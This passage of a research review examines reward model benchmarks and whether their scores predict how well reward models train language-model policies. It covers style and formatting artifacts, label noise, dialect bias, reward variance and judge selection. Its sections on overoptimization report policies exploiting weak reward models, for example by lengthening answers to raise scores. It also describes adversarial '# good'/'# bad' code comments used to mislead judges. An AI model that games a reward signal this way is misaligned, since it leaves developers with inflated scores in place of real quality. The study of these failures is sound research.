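| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

Style can also mislead a large general model. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron depends on style as much as the early Skywork model did, and GPT-4o scores almost 25 points lower when the wrong answer is the more heavily styled one. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the right answer is plainer.

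Polished text can also mislead chat models, as in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, where the wrong answers are fluent but off-target. GPT-4o scores 96.1 on the ordinary Chat section but 76.1 on Chat Hard, and Gemini 1.5 Pro falls from 94.1 to 77.0. The early 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 87.3 on Chat Hard. Its training data included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected answer looks good but contains a specific error.

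### Small changes in wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some edits paraphrased the text or added typing errors. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of wrong code.

The study covered seven scalar models and three generative ones, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but no commercial chat models. The edits lowered accuracy for both types and at all sizes, sometimes to below 50%. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so wording affected the ranking as well as the scores.

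Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. Each training answer y had a human rating s and a machine-written paraphrase ỹ. The training loss penalized any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term makes the score match the rating. The second makes the two versions score alike, and its weight, α, is set to 10. The next table gives accuracy on the original items and average accuracy after all applicable edits.

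| RewardBench section | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The edits lower the scores of ordinarily trained reward models by 9 to 21 points. Some edits make the task harder, such as shifting each letter of the prompt along the alphabet or deleting words, so not all of the drop is evidence that a reward model is shallow. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, and it alone lowers scores by 5 to 12 points.

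The penalty reduced the accuracy lost to editing in every section, even though the model was trained only on paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original items by 2 to 6 points. Part of the original score may have depended on the exact wording, but the penalty may also have made the model worse at judging responses.

### Clues left by the way items were made

Each of RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs contains a correct solution written by a human and an incorrect one written by a model. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, while the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would get every pair right.

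When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats of the correct and incorrect answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. The swap makes format a clue to the wrong answer, so accuracy without the clue probably lies between those figures. If it were 84%, the clue would add about 11 points to the mathematics score. Mathematics makes up half of one of RewardBench's four main sections, so the clue would add only about 1.4 points to the average, but many leading models are separated by less.

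Deliberate errors can also make a benchmark easier than real use. Reward models spot them more easily than accidental ones, as results from RewardBench 2's Factuality domain show. All the wrong answers in RM-Bench's chat section contain deliberate errors, so scores there may overstate how well a model would catch ordinary mistakes.

A similar effect might explain part of the small models' large lead on Focus. Malik and colleagues created the wrong answers in that domain with a method from LLMBar, the collection that supplies most of Chat Hard. A reward model trained on pairs made in a similar way would have an advantage over a chat model without such training. The OffsetBias pairs in the Skywork data may have given reward models this advantage, which would fit Llama 3.1 8B's much higher Focus score after training on that data than on the Tulu data.

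This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two training sets differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers could train the same model with and without the OffsetBias pairs and compare the Focus scores. They could also test the models on new off-topic answers written by hand. If the small models' lead disappeared on those, the lead would have come from familiarity with the method.

### Wrong labels

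Wrong labels usually lower a good model's score. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, a share e of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The benchmark will report

measured accuracy = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e

The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong, which the benchmark counts as correct. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect model scores 95%.

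Random label errors also shrink the gap between two models to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. A true lead of 10 points shows up as 9 with 5% wrong labels and as 5 with 25%. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but the benchmark needs more items to show it reliably.

Systematic labeling errors are more serious because a reward model that shares the labeler's mistakes can outscore a more accurate one.

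It is hard to say how many labels in RewardBench are wrong. Liu and colleagues note that its developers checked the pairs by hand but don't describe the process in detail. The experimental 40M variant scores 97.8, so at most about 2% of the labels can be wrong, after allowing for how the benchmark weights its sections. The share could be higher if the model makes some of the same mistakes as the labels.

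People's votes are much less consistent, so high scores on them are harder to interpret. On the votes in PPE, GPT-4o scores 67.7, the V2 Llama model 77.3 and the 40M variant 79.8. Whether a model can reach 80% without exploiting quirks of the test depends on how often two visitors would vote the same way on the same comparison. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the 40M variant predicts popular taste very well or has learned something specific to the test.

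Training labels contain errors too. In a check by Liu and colleagues, labels from language models alone agreed with human judgment 75% of the time on objective questions, compared with 81% for labels from people alone and 93% for their method combining the two. On subjective questions the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. Disagreement on a subjective question isn't necessarily an error, since two people can reasonably want different answers.

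### Preference for a model's own family

Reward models tend to score answers from their own model family slightly higher, and this bias can also get into training labels. This may have happened in the 2024 Skywork data, where ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, had scored all the Magpie answers. It often rated answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct above those by the much larger Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B model's answers before choosing which pairs to keep.

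Family preference would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Liu and colleagues thought ArmoRM might be less reliable on text from larger models. The answers were also to different prompts, and reward scores are not strictly comparable across prompts. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on the Skywork pairs could inherit ArmoRM's biases, because ArmoRM's ratings determined which answer counted as better in almost three quarters of them.

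### Biases that accuracy hides

A reward model can treat some users' language unfairly and still score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 high-ranking reward models on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' agreement with human preferences was about four points lower on average for the African American Language texts. The models also often scored the mainstream version higher, and tended to favor mainstream replies even when the prompt was in African American Language.

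A benchmark that reported results by dialect would show the drop in accuracy but might not show the lower scores. Suppose a reward model gives two answers in mainstream English scores of 3.0 and 2.0, and takes 1.5 points off any answer in African American Language. If both answers are in that dialect, they score 1.5 and 0.5, so the better answer still wins and pairwise accuracy doesn't change. But the better answer in African American Language, at 1.5, now loses to the worse one in mainstream English, at 2.0.

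Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they edited RewardBench, where some edits changed the scores a great deal but hardly affected which answer scored highest. An evaluator can look for such shifts by scoring two versions of an answer that should be equally good and comparing the scores. Ordinary benchmarks don't do this, because they only check which of several different answers scores highest.

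## Does a higher benchmark score produce a better trained model?

A higher benchmark score does not reliably produce a better trained model. Benchmark scores predict fairly well how a reward model will do at picking answers in best-of-N sampling, but they are poor predictors of how well it will train a policy. Some high-scoring reward models have barely improved the policies trained with them, while some with middling scores have produced considerable improvement.

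In best-of-N sampling, the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, much as it does on a benchmark, but during training the policy keeps producing new answers, including some that the reward model misjudges.

### Nine reward models and one policy

Frick and colleagues tested this for PPE in September 2024. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and all nine reward models scored the same answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a copy of the model on those pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model picked their training data.

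Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They cast 12,190 votes in six days, and Frick and colleagues converted these votes into Arena Scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The table's last column gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes, as listed in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

| Reward model used | Arena Score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on PPE votes |
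|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6 |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0 |
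| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3 |

Athene-RM-8B raised the policy's score from 1178 to 1209. On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so even a successful run made a modest difference. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement, including Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest, whose policy scored 1172.

RewardBench scores would have predicted these results poorly. The larger Skywork model was then at the top of RewardBench, but neither it nor the smaller one improved the policy. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena Scores. They tested only reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, so the finding applies to choosing among strong candidates and doesn't imply that very low scores are good.

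PPE's own measurements did better, with a correlation of 0.77. But nine reward models are very few for estimating a correlation. The standard way to get a confidence interval is to transform the correlation into a quantity z whose error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ · log( (1 + 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ) = 1.02

standard error of z = 1 / √(9 − 3) = 0.41

The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts to a correlation between about 0.22 and 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. Even this range is probably too optimistic, because Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and prompt types against the same nine results, and the best of many correlations is likely to be partly luck.

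The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. The correlation between the accuracies in the table and Arena Score is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without them. The same team, which included four of PPE's authors, developed both models. That could not have influenced the blind votes, but it makes the two models less independent as evidence.

A reward model's accuracy on individual votes predicted the training results better than its ability to rank whole chat models, which had almost no correlation with those results. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranks chat models almost as people do, but the policy trained with it didn't improve. LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and ranking correlation to choose a judge for comparing chat models. A reward model's results on its weakest prompt categories predicted the training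 results better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

### Best-of-16 sampling and PPO

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both best-of-N sampling and training. For the first comparison, a version of Tulu 3 8B that had only supervised training generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

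With 113 reward models, the same calculation as before gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models share training data or a starting model. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were right, so it mattered less which answer a reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy may therefore see smaller differences between reward models.

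Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the best-of-16 results, and Math strongly predicted results on mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, although Focus accounts for well over half of the leading Skywork model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in these two domains. Staying on topic may still matter to users, but the best-of-16 results don't measure how much.

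For the training comparison, Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. They averaged the policy's scores on nine tests and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The starting policy scored 54.1. The best-of-16 averages in the table use a different set of tests, so they can only be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
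|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Training with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score only slightly, to 54.5, while training with one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the resulting policies' scores differ by only 1.2.

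Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, it is −0.72, although the correlation with best-of-16 results for the same 14 models is 0.66. In this experiment, the benchmark could be used to rule out a terrible reward model, but choosing the highest scorer from the remaining 14 would have produced the worst PPO policy among them.

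Using other benchmarks to pick a reward model would have led to the same bad choice. The three Llama-based reward models score between 88.6 and 89.3 on the first RewardBench, higher than all nine in the first row.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues blame the weaker results on a mismatch between reward model and policy. The nine reward models that worked well came from the same Tulu family as the policy and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The other five differed in one of these respects. Three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. The other two were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The gap remained when they repeated the runs for the Llama-based models with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

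Mismatch is a plausible explanation, but all 17 runs started from the same policy. If it is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do best when the policy is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which these runs didn't test.

PPE's results suggest that sharing a starting model with the policy is not enough for a reward model to improve it. The smaller Skywork reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model that Frick and colleagues trained, but it brought no improvement. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from an unrelated family, added 26 points. The difference may lie in the training method. PPE used DPO, in which the reward model scores only answers from the untrained policy, while in PPO it has to keep scoring answers as the policy changes.

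Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model. A developer would use the same data and training settings, but start from a model in the same family as the policy. This is only partly possible for the leading Skywork model, because its 26 million training pairs are not public. The finished model could still be a good choice for best-of-N sampling, where the match with the policy mattered much less.

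### When the policy exploits the reward model

Training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of these answers are good, and others are overrated. Training for long enough can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stops improving or falls.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained with small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B, which a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded separately. The small judges' scores rose to very high levels during training. When the small judge didn't reason before its verdict, the larger model's grades eventually fell to a very low point. When it did reason, the grades peaked higher and fell less. A benchmark probably wouldn't detect this decline, because its fixed answers don't include the ones a policy learns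 to produce when it is trained to raise a particular judge's scores.

In the simplest account of overoptimization, a reward model's score r is the true quality r* plus random noise z:

r = r* + z

If both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_r for quality and σ for noise, then an answer that scores one point above average is, on average, better by

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²) points

When a reward model's score contains equal amounts of quality and noise, its pairwise accuracy is 75% and half of any gain in score is real. At 60% accuracy only about a tenth of the gain is real, and at 90% about nine tenths. If reward models worked like this, a developer could work out from accuracy alone how much to discount a rising score. Quality would also never fall as the score rose, because higher-scoring answers would always be better on average.

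Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared this account with the behavior of real reward models. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each of the ten took a turn as the standard of true quality, and the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they trained one policy on the copy and one on the standard, and calculated

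share of the possible gain = (quality with copy − starting quality) / (quality with standard − starting quality)

The copy's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. These correlations are useful, but copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. As selection intensified, true quality hardly fell in some best-of-N pairings but clearly dropped in others. Simple random noise can't explain the drops, which require errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. For example, a reward model might judge most ordinary answers correctly but badly overrate very long ones.

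Wen and colleagues also found that the most informative test pairs depend on how a developer will use the reward model. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-N results. Pairs of very good and middling answers were better for predicting PPO results, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the scale. The reward model's accuracy on math had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on math prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on them.

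Small reward models may be easier to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the policy with the best style-corrected score on Arena-Hard. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length was much more stable with the largest. The largest also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference on code. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better Arena-Hard result, and resistance to exploitation mattered more.

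The length of training can also change which judge looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained 4-billion-parameter policies using judges of the same size. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with a judge trained for the task and 476 with an untrained one. When the judges reasoned first, the rating reached 803 with a trained judge but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge. In a separate experiment with different checkpoints of one judge, the most accurate checkpoint was not necessarily the best for training.

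### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, while training with PPO also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. They call the variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the mean) reward variance.

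Suppose a policy gives each of four possible answers to a prompt a probability of 25%. Two reward models, both with scales from −1 to 1, rank the answers in the same correct order.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| D (worst) | −0.9 | −0.09 |

Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%, so a benchmark would rate them equally. But the second uses most of its scale to give low scores to gibberish that this policy never writes, and it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy does write. The reward variance is 0.45 for the first model and 0.0045 for the second.

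In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A training step changes an answer's logit by

step size × probability × (score − average score)

With a step size of 1, answer A's logit rises by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 under the first reward model and by 0.0225 under the second. After one step, A's probability is 30.9% with the first and 25.6% with the second.

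Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least some constant divided by the cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the second model's variance is 100 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long, and the actual time can be much longer. They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one if it gives a very high score to one good answer.

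Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Five ordinary reward models picked the better of two answers from the policy between 59% and 66% of the time. A sixth, artificial model ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but with much smaller gaps between scores. It improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, and they note that the artificial one is part of the reason the correlation with accuracy is negative.

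Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. Early in training, an ordinary reward model improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's scores did, because it gave different answers scores that were further apart. But true quality levelled off sooner with ordinary reward models, and it could start to fall.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, since different policies produce different answers. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model varied by policy. One reward model with a low RewardBench score of 65.4 had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the rewards it gave rose fastest during training. It was too inaccurate for this to result in better answers.

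For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the order in which the reward model ranks the responses matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict training results.

The training algorithm can remove part of the problem. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, so it would treat the two reward models in the example identically. But the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same score, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge produces such groups. Scalar reward models almost never produce ties, so a small one could have an advantage in training even over a chat model with better judgment.

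### When a mistake helps

Shang and colleagues, who work in the same research group as Razin, show how a mistaken score can speed up training. Suppose the best answer to a prompt deserves 1.0, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. If the policy is much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, training on these correct scores first makes the mediocre answer more likely. The policy can then keep writing that answer for a very long time, because it rarely writes anything better. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy to the best answer sooner. But a benchmark would count that score as an error if it placed the mediocre answer below a worse one.

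To test how much this matters in practice, Shang and colleagues trained each of four policies with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such answers more common. This version usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

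### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Chat-model judges can also look better on paper than in use. In March 2026, Landesberg reported that GPT-5's ratings of Chatbot Arena answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider good enough. But when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers, it achieved little. Landesberg measured this as

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

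GPT-5's recovery was 21%, so choosing by its ratings lost almost four fifths of the possible gain.

Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge rates all four 9 out of 10, its ratings correctly show that the answers are fairly good, but choosing by those ratings gives an average quality of 0.74, the same as choosing at random.

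GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 61% when it compared two answers directly instead of rating each one. Landesberg studied only selection, but the finding is also relevant to training because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

### How well newer benchmarks predict later use

The more a task resembles the benchmark, the better the benchmark is likely to predict results on it. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for judging answers that involve text, audio and images. Its scores correlate at 0.94 with later performance on material similar to the benchmark's and at 0.72 on other material. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for 88% of the variation in performance on similar material and 52% on other material. A developer's own prompts may differ from the benchmark's even more than that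 other material does.

Narrower benchmarks don't necessarily predict performance in use any better. Ma and colleagues compared how reward models ranked on Personalized RewardBench with how they ranked in use, and found a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two older tests of personalization had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values could come from comparing just six reward models. If only six were compared, the results are too uncertain to show that any of the three tests is useful for choosing a reward model.

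A judge's reasons may be more informative than its verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between trained judges' accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies they trained. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the judges' accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, too close together to separate good judges from bad ones. On the same benchmark, a score that also counted whether the judges' reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. This suggests that judges who reach correct verdicts for bad reasons may go wrong on the new answers that appear during training. The measure doesn't work for scalar reward models, because they give no reasons.

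### Small reward models against frontier judges

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have trained the same policy once with a small reward model and once with a frontier chat model as the judge, and compared the results. It is therefore unknown whether the small reward models that beat frontier chat models on benchmarks would also train better policies.

The closest comparison comes from Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who tested two kinds of judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Both kinds decide whether an answer to a science question meets each item on a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A generative judge is an ordinary Qwen3 chat model that writes a yes-or-no verdict. A probe is a small classifier, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, that predicts the verdict from the internal state of an unchanged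 Qwen3 model.

They used GRPO to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge, and GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 1. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The middle column shows how well each type of judge matched GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of answers, where 1 is perfect. The probes used in training had the same design as the probes in that column but learned from fewer labels.

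| Judge used for training | Match with GPT-4o's labels | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter generative judge and the two larger probes. The 8-billion-parameter probe matched GPT-4o's labels most closely but produced the worst policy in the table. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored many answers near the end of the scale, which again left GRPO with little reward variance to learn from.

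The small probe's win over the generative judge is less certain because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final policies. The generative judge was not trained on those labels, so some of the probe's advantage may come from matching GPT-4o's standards more closely. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them and preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72, but they did not compare the two trained policies with each other. The probe-trained policy also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA, a science test with an answer key, so at least part of its progress doesn't depend on GPT-4o's grading.

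The experiment is good evidence that a small specialized judge can train a policy better than a larger general one. But none of the judges that supplied rewards was a frontier chat model, and an untrained Qwen3-8B is a much weaker baseline than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.7.

The 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues also comes close to a direct comparison. A small reward model trained a slightly better policy when DeepSeek-R1 judged the doubtful pairs. But the experiment did not include a policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it doesn't show which of the two would train the better policy.

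Such comparisons are rare partly because they are expensive. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training separate policies as the strongest test of its judges, but says this would have required several full training runs. It instead uses a knockout tournament, in which each judge repeatedly compared pairs until one of eight answers remained. In creative writing, the answers picked by the best judge won 7.6 percentage points more often than those picked by a judge trained with a standard method. The tournament tests selection among existing answers, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge.

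A direct test would train one policy with each type of judge on the same prompts and continue both runs long enough for overoptimization to appear. People or automatic checks would have to grade the results, because a chat model might favor a policy trained on its own judgments. The test would also need more than one starting policy, since the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.
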